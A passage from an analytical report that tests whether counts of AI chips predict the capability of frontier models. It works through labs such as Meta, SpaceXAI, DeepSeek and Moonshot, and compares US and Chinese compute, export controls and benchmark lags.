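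For Google, the method was weakest at the last step, from effective compute to a capability score, because an index can only include models that outsiders have been able to test. Google's September rank could mean that it had a stronger unreleased model through the summer, or that it was having trouble training one. Analysts should therefore be careful about inferring what a lab can do, as opposed to what it has released, from a gap of a few months between flagships.

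### Meta before and after its hiring drive

Meta is the clearest case of a lab with many chips and a weak model. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, when the leading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.6. OpenAI had passed Maverick's score seven months earlier, and DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips than Meta, had matched it with V3 in December 2024.

The method failed mainly in the step from training compute to effective compute. Meta had the chips for large training runs, but even Llama 4 Behemoth, which took more training compute than GPT-4, did not clearly outperform its competitors. Maverick also lacked the reasoning training that was then improving other labs' models. GPT-4.5, the strongest model without such training, scored 137.6, which was 4.6 points above Maverick. Reasoning training could therefore account for the other 7 points of Maverick's 11.6-point gap to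 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded with a hiring drive for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI reports that he offered top researchers enormous pay and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 152.6, almost 20 points more than Maverick. The top score rose by 14 points in the same year, so Meta's gap to the best model shrank from 11.6 points to 6.0.

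Meta kept improving over the summer but didn't get closer to the front. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a gain of eight points on its index in three months. The model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and was nine points behind Claude Fable 5. On Epoch AI's index, Meta was 7.3 points behind the leader by mid-August, a slightly larger gap than in April.

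In September, Muse Spark 1.3 lifted Meta to third place among all labs on the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), one evaluation, on which the previous version had scored 35%, contributed more to the model's higher score than any other. A lab's rank can therefore depend heavily on a few tests. Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October as its most capable line, scored 44 on the rebuilt index, 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

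Meta's hiring drive is a rare chance to see what talent can do for a lab that already has chips. The company recovered in less than a year, which suggests that poor methods had been holding it back. But it also appears to have moved more of its chips from advertising and recommendations to frontier AI, and in late 2025 it signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new researchers from that of the extra compute. Meta has recovered to within about six months of the leaders but has not yet closed the remaining gap any further.

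### SpaceXAI's large training runs

SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five, yet Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is higher than its estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A training run of that size would occupy 200,000 H100s for more than three months at 30% utilisation. SpaceXAI could commit an unusually large share of its chips to one model because most of them were at two campuses and it had fewer customers to serve than OpenAI.

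In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 146.9, only 0.6 points below the leading model, OpenAI's o3-pro, but this was a modest result for the compute it used. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 141.8 in February with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used fifteen times as much compute, which should have put it about 14 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was only 5 points ahead.

At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI ranked fifth by chip count and its models ranked fourth. These ranks were close because two errors roughly cancelled out. The company got more training compute from its chips than their number suggested, but it got less capability from that compute than its competitors did. An analyst who knew the size of Grok 4's training run, but not its score, would have made a worse prediction than one who had only counted chips.

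SpaceXAI had been trailing when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which was about to take the lead. That campus had held almost half of SpaceXAI's compute in December, but SpaceX was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so its total may not have fallen for long.

SpaceXAI's models still improved. Peers reports in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that it introduced Grok 4.5 in July jointly with Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX was about to acquire. The two companies had agreed to share Colossus compute and develop models together, so Cursor's staff and knowledge of programming may have contributed as much as the chips.

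How close the next model, Grok 4.6, came to the frontier depends on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below the leader, and said SpaceXAI was back at the frontier. But Epoch AI's index put Grok 4.6 five points below GPT-5.6 Sol, or about four months of progress. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Elon Musk expected Grok 4.7 to "exceed all current models".

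Artificial Analysis gives the same model, Grok 4.6, a score of 31 on its rebuilt Intelligence Index. The newer tests are harder, so this score isn't comparable with the earlier one, but Grok 4.6 is now far below the other labs' flagships. According to the International Business Times, Musk said in November that the still unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Microsoft and Amazon as landlords

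Microsoft and Amazon own some of the world's largest chip stocks, but their own models have never led. In 2024, Microsoft bought more than twice as many of Nvidia's Hopper chips as Meta. Microsoft's Phi-4, released that December, scored 131.0 on Epoch AI's index, 5.6 points below the best model at the time. Amazon's Nova Pro, from the same month, scored 123.9, a level GPT-4 had passed 21 months earlier.

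Epoch AI's index had no newer model from either company by mid-August 2026. It only includes models with results on at least four benchmarks, so their absence may partly reflect a lack of testing. Still, Epoch AI considers the internal labs at Google and Meta much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon, and presumes they use much more compute.

The method fails here because the company that owns chips may not be the one using them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of their compute, some of it to other companies that use it to build frontier models. Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 40% of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. To estimate either company's own capability, an analyst would have to subtract the rented chips, but neither company publishes how much compute is left for its own researchers.

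Ranking the five labs by the chips they or their parent companies owned, rather than the chips they could use, would put Google first, Meta second and SpaceXAI third, with OpenAI and Anthropic tied for last because they own so few. The rank correlation with the November 2026 capability order would be about −0.6, compared with 0.7 for the chips the labs could use.

When a contract ends, a chip owner such as Microsoft or Amazon could give the chips to its own lab instead of renting them out again, an option its tenants lack. Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests that chips alone would not make that lab competitive, but Meta's later recovery suggests that an owner could become competitive within about a year if it were also willing to hire researchers and redirect compute.

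## Testing the method on DeepSeek and Moonshot

The American labs had such similar amounts of compute that their chip counts gave little basis for ranking them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had far less, so the method clearly predicts that their best models would be about a year or more behind. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, were much closer than that.

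### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US export controls. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model. A month later it released R1, which it made by training V3 further in reasoning.

DeepSeek stated in its V3 technical report that training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many investors took this for the whole cost of a near-frontier model, and a week after R1's release Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

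The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. As a rental price for one run, it also excludes salaries and idle chips. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reasoning training added only 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000.

As the cost of a final run, $5.6 million is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by what the chips could have done at their full 16-bit speed gives the utilisation:

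3.3 × 10^24 / (2.788 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 33%

That is a normal figure for pre-training, so the numbers aren't evidence of a larger hidden run. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, so it didn't need unusually good engineering to reach this rate. Epoch AI still thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

### Three counts of DeepSeek's chips

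DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and some commentators treated that cluster as its whole stock. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, but thought that only about 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. The other 30,000 were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with tighter export rules. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed. Adding High-Flyer's A100s gives:

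10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) + (10,000 × 0.315) ≈ 27,700 H100e

Two estimates of "50,000 chips" therefore differ almost twofold in computing power. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024. At 12 index points for ten times the compute, the three counts give these forecasts:

| Count of DeepSeek's chips | H100e | OpenAI's advantage | Predicted points behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
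| V3's training cluster only | 2,048 | 188× | 27 |
| SemiAnalysis, with the A100s | 27,700 | 14× | 14 |
| Wang | 50,000 | 8× | 11 |

SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index put the best Chinese model only about 3 points behind in January 2025. All three forecasts underestimated DeepSeek, and the one based on the training cluster was by far the worst.

### Why R1 came so close to o1

Comparing training runs instead of fleets improves the prediction only a little. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 about 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. That tenfold gap should have put R1 about 12 points behind o1.

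Much of the difference comes from the age of the two base models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before V3. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods across the field improved by 10× a year. At that rate, V3 could have been 3.8 times as efficient as GPT-4o just by being newer, which would shrink the effective gap to 2.6× and the forecast to 5 points. At 3× a year, the forecast would be about 9 points.

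DeepSeek's own ideas, its use of other companies' outputs and luck would then have to explain another 2 to 6 points. None of this requires an extraordinary breakthrough. Even without an allowance for age, R1 would need to be only 5.6 times as efficient as o1, and the spread between individual models in the 809-model regression implies that one model has at least that large an advantage over another about a fifth of the time.

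The chip count would have worked well as an upper limit on what DeepSeek could train. At 30% utilisation, 27,700 H100e could perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, 16 times R1's training compute. The cluster used for V3 took only about 57 days to train it. With any of the three chip counts, an analyst would have concluded that DeepSeek could have trained R1 on its own chips.

When R1 came out, OpenAI also had a stronger model, o3, which it had announced in December 2024 but did not release until April 2025. The gap between released models therefore understated OpenAI's lead. Later in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security, adoption and even cost, although low cost had made DeepSeek famous.

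### The chips behind Kimi K3

Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba supplied, and that these chips made up a substantial part of its total compute. Several sources told Bloomberg that the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement, and it declined to say which chips it provided.

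Moonshot may also have had newer chips. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwells. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, says the US accused Moonshot of both buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented them, which was generally legal at the time, or bought them, which would break US rules. The Next Web's summary names Thailand, but its fuller account mentions only the region.

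Another disputed report followed in November. According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, Bloomberg saw documents, which Moonshot disputes, in which the company agreed to rent 32 servers with B300s, a Blackwell chip that the United States bans from sale to China. At the usual eight chips per server and roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, the deal would add only about 640 H100e, so it matters more as evidence about access to banned chips than as a share of Moonshot's compute.

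### How much training 20,000 chips allow

An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed. At 30% utilisation for 90 days, the cluster could perform:

20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about twice the training compute of GPT-4 and an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier that scored 10 points lower than Kimi K3.

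A developer's own figures for model size and training text would normally provide a check. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. But Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out that Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, the chip-hours, or the number or type of chips. NVIDIA also lists the amount of training text as undisclosed.

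The calculation can still run backwards. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cover about 74 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the previous generation, *Kimi K2* (2025), on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long 20,000 chips would need to pre-train Kimi K3 on different amounts of text:

| Training text | FLOP | Days on H200s | Days on H20s |
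|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, as for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 19 | 126 |
| 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^25 | 37 | 245 |
| 74 trillion tokens | 4.6 × 10^25 | 90 | 600 |

Alibaba has refused to name the chip, which therefore leaves an almost sevenfold uncertainty, larger than any plausible error in the number of chips. If Kimi K3 was trained on as much text as Kimi K2, even H20s could have finished the training, though it would have taken four months.

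For pre-training, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP looks more like an upper limit than a best guess, unless Moonshot used Blackwells too. Using that much compute would require almost five times as much text as Kimi K2 did. Moonshot also needed chips for reinforcement learning. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company created 51.2 million isolated computer environments for training and testing the model. It also trained nine specialised teacher models and distilled them into one.

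### How Moonshot made training more efficient

Moonshot AI claims in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes in design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Three of the design changes concern how information moves through the model.

The first, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the cost of long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so twice as much text means about four times as much work. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a table of fixed size, S, and updates it at each token:

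S ← D × S

S ← S + β × k × (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

k is a list of 128 numbers that works like an address, and v is the content to store there. The first line fades old content, and D sets a separate rate for each row. In the second line, Sᵀk is what the table currently holds at that address, and β sets how far the new content replaces it. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is.

A table of fixed size can't reproduce every detail from far back in the input, so Moonshot kept full attention in 24 of the model's 93 layers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in an earlier experimental model, the new attention cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast with million-token inputs. These savings are mainly in inference on long inputs, so they don't show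 how much training compute Moonshot saved.

The second change, Attention Residuals, helps the model's later layers use the output of earlier ones. Ordinarily, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes what the first layers contributed. With Attention Residuals, each layer learns which groups of earlier layers to draw on. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at 1.25×, or 20% less training compute.

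Moonshot also expanded the mixture of experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, where Kimi K2 used 8 of 384. The experts sit on different chips, so using more of them normally means sending more data between chips. Moonshot avoided this by compressing each token's data to half its width before sending it:

Kimi K2: 8 experts × 7,168 numbers = 57,344

Kimi K3: 16 experts × 3,584 numbers = 57,344

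With so many experts, some can receive far more tokens than others, leaving the chips that hold the others waiting. Moonshot calculates an adjustment to each expert's selection score so that all experts get nearly equal work. In a batch of 56,000 tokens, for example, each of the 896 experts should process 1,000. Balancing the work raises utilisation and lets the same chips perform more useful FLOP.

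If the gains multiply, Attention Residuals accounts for 1.25× of the 2.5× total, which leaves 2× for everything else, including better data. That total is not unusually large for the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, since the field as a whole probably improves by 3× to 10× a year. Moonshot's published innovations helped it keep up with the leaders but are too small to explain how it got so close to them.

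scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates that Moonshot's scores on Epoch AI's index were rising by 13.8 points a year. At 12 points per tenfold increase, that takes about 14 times as much effective compute each year. A 2.5× efficiency gain covers only about a third of this on a logarithmic scale. The rest must have come from more training compute, reinforcement learning or distillation.

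In the technical report, Moonshot argues that makers of open models had neglected larger pre-training runs and would fall further behind unless they caught up. It does not conclude that clever design could replace scale, and Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2. Analysts quoted by Liu (2026) in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* still expected demand for compute to keep rising.

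### How capable Kimi K3 was

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks and acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gaps vary widely:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (hard software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
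| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, few tested serious mathematics, and none tested cybersecurity. When Epoch AI itself ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

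*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, covers one of the missing areas and found Kimi K3 well behind the best US models. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

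Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, on both tests. The evaluation was preliminary and narrow, and the testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It can't establish how far behind Kimi K3 was in general, but it shows that a model can look level with the leaders on its developer's benchmarks while lagging badly in a field those benchmarks omit. In November 2025, CAISI had similarly found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind leading US models overall.

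The measured lag also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis' index, which then weighted agents and coding heavily, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Using a preliminary score on Epoch AI's broader index, scaling01 found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, close to the just over four months in Epoch AI's later data. Some commentators claimed an even smaller gap. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

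### Checking the forecast for Kimi K3

Claude Fable 5 came out five weeks before Kimi K3, so Anthropic is a natural comparison. It had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose the Alibaba cluster held H200s and made up half of Moonshot's compute. Moonshot then had 40,000 H100e, about a thirtieth of Anthropic's fleet. The corrections from the earlier steps change the forecast as follows:

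| Correction | Remaining compute gap | Predicted points behind |
|---|---|---|
| None: usable chips only | 30× | 18 |
| Larger share of compute for final runs (2.4×) | 13× | 13 |
| Distillation (3×) | 4.2× | 7.5 |

The first correction assumes that Moonshot divided its R&D spending as MiniMax did, and that Anthropic divided its spending as OpenAI did. The second assumes that the US accusations of distillation are broadly right. Kimi K3 was actually 5.2 points behind the leader, which is an effective gap of about 2.7×.

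After both corrections, a factor of about 1.5 remains unexplained. Moonshot's methods could have been that much better, or its chip supply could have been that much larger. Another 10,000 Blackwells would have raised its fleet from 40,000 to about 65,000 H100e, enough to account for the difference.

The good fit is less impressive than it looks, because suitable corrections are easy to pick once the result is known. The forecast is 14 points with Z.ai's division of spending and a small gain from distillation, but 4 points with MiniMax's division and a large gain. An analyst working in June 2026 could have justified any forecast in that range, which is equivalent to being three months to a year behind. The uncorrected forecast of 18 points was clearly wrong.

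### Too few chips to serve Kimi K3

The chip count was a better guide to how many people Moonshot could serve. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) also attributes the suspension to a rapid influx of users.

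Kimi K3's size helps explain the shortage. Even with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. An H200 has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so ten could barely hold one copy, with no room for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends running the model on groups of at least 64 chips. All 20,000 chips from Alibaba would make only about 310 such groups, with none left for training the next model.

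Publishing the model's weights eased this constraint for users, because other companies could then run Kimi K3 on their own chips. It did not give Moonshot more compute for research.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the rule on remote access

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, three months after Kimi K3. The company said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the large gap that government testers found in July was a poor guide to what Moonshot could do in October. A chip count could not have predicted either the improvement over Kimi K3 or the drop from removing the data. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index in early December.

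On November 19, the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule reduces the compute that Chinese developers can rent abroad but does not change the number of chips in China, so counting only those chips would miss its effect.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. If chips are the main limit on its pace, that implies about half of its usable compute is abroad. The estimate is rough, and Moonshot has reason to stress the damage if it wants the rule relaxed.

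If each release still brings the same improvement, doubling the interval between releases would halve Moonshot's progress from about 14 index points a year to 7. Kimi K3 starts 5.2 points behind the leaders, so if they keep gaining 14 points a year, Moonshot would be about 12 points behind after a year. Its lag would grow from a little over four months to more than ten. If Moonshot instead releases a comparable successor on its old schedule, in the first half of 2027, then either it has kept much of its access to foreign chips or its progress depends on them less than it expects.

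## Testing the method on nations

The United States has roughly five to seven times as much AI compute as China, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If chip counts predict capability for countries as well as for companies, the size of the compute gap should explain the length of the lag, and a wider gap should lead to a longer lag.

### How much compute each country has

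Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. If the same shares apply to the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million.

These figures cover chips inside each country. ChinaTalk also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a Chinese total of 2.8 million H100e (90% interval: 1.8 to 4.8 million). On that count, the American lead is about fivefold.

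A second analyst at ChinaTalk got the same 2.8 million by working backwards from what China uses its chips for. Serving chatbots, businesses, recommendation systems and surveillance takes an estimated 237,000 H100e of continuous work. If 55% of inference chips are busy at any moment, China needs 431,000 H100e for inference. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 558,000. The analyst assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and dividing by that share gives about 2.8 million.

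The last step counts idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. On average, about 271,000 H100e are in use, including 34,000 for training. Dividing that number by 20% gives only 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is partly a coincidence.

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to another check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed, or half as many at its 8-bit speed. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's own count of about 1.8 million chips inside China. A total of around 2 million in the country, and nearly 3 million including rentals, seems reasonable for that date.

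Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* relays an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, which fits this estimate only if the Chinese total is limited to chips inside China. Including rented chips would put that total about 60% above OpenAI's.

In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). This gap is much larger than the fivefold to sevenfold figures, but those compare countries, while Lin was comparing labs. Many Chinese developers share a national stock that is little bigger than OpenAI's fleet, so each has far less compute than OpenAI.

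Lin added that daily demand used up the vast majority of Chinese labs' compute. If a Chinese company had a tenth of OpenAI's chips and used 80% of them to serve customers, it would have about 35,000 H100e left for research, compared with 870,000 at OpenAI. A tenfold gap in chips would become a 25-fold gap in research compute. This probably describes Alibaba better than start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai, where R&D took most of the compute spending in 2025.

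### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk divides China's compute among four sources:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

American export rules limited which chips Chinese companies could legally import. They could buy A100s until October 2022. For the next year, they could buy the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but almost the same arithmetic speed as the originals. After October 2023, they bought about 1.5 million H20s, until Washington stopped those sales in April 2025. Because the H20 does arithmetic so slowly, those 1.5 million chips equal only 224,000 H100e. However, the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably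 better than the H100 for inference.

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supplied the rest.

Rented chips are the largest source and the hardest to count. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figures is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that cloud companies offer about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100e for rent, and that rented American cloud compute could be raising China's total by more than 60%. ChinaTalk's figures imply an increase of 56%.

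The smuggling estimate may be too low for late 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 826 to 1,454 watts per H100e, that is between 1.0 and 1.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 through 2025. Part of the difference could be chips that arrived in 2026.

Their evidence includes the average price of servers that China imports through Malaysia and Indonesia, which is $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these probably contain AI chips. They also point out that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. That gap is weaker evidence, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them.

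### Why Chinese chips run models more often than they train them

During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so a faulty chip or a slow connection can delay the whole run. Inference is easier to divide because each small group of chips runs its own copy of a model, and a crash interrupts only that group.

Chinese chips are weakest in the areas that training demands most. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Huawei's custom network moved data between chips at less than half the speed of Nvidia's. Developers also complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. At SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, fewer than half of the chips produced reportedly worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data, developers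 trained more than 90% on Western hardware.

ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. A year later, Wu and colleagues inferred the same division from job advertisements. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them.

There may be exceptions. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If these were Huawei Ascends, the cluster was equivalent to 17,000 to 38,000 H100s, about as much computing power as the 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly used for Kimi K3. Domestic chips may therefore be good enough for a large training run, though it would need more power and engineering work.

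Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. It therefore uses 2,100 watts per H100e, two and a half times the figure for Nvidia's GB200. The site has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

About 1.7 million of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e are well suited to training large models. The rest are Chinese-made chips, H20s and a similar AMD chip. About 60% of the well-suited compute is abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use it for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that these delays shouldn't matter, which seems right because the chips in a training run mostly communicate with each other inside the data centre. The US restriction on remote access in November 2026 therefore affects more than half of the compute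 that Chinese labs would most want for training.

### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies have developed every leading model on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a similar lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

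CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two with questions that are not public. Some of its scores were:

| Benchmark | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
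| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | From a public platform | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three tests but scored 14 to 17 points lower on the others. Tuning to public questions can't fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro also did badly on cybersecurity challenges from a public platform. DeepSeek may have put less work into these skills.

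*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent lag, based on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. Measured at the model's release on October 23, it would be 52 days. The lag is shortest in each cycle at release, so a figure taken then will always be lower than the average over the cycle.

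Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor's weights came out roughly 100 days later. If no other open model had overtaken K3 in that time, its lag would have grown to 195 days and averaged almost five months.

Open-weight and Chinese models are also different groups. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service, so a series on open models omits it. American companies also release open models. By Raschka's measure, the best of these, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly three months more than the Chinese leader. An analyst who judged American capability by American open models would conclude that China was ahead.

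Even on one index, a lag can look larger in points than in months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress rather than four. The two measures differ because the lag in months depends on when the leading models passed a given score. If they passed it recently and then jumped far ahead, the lag can be short while the gap in points is wide.

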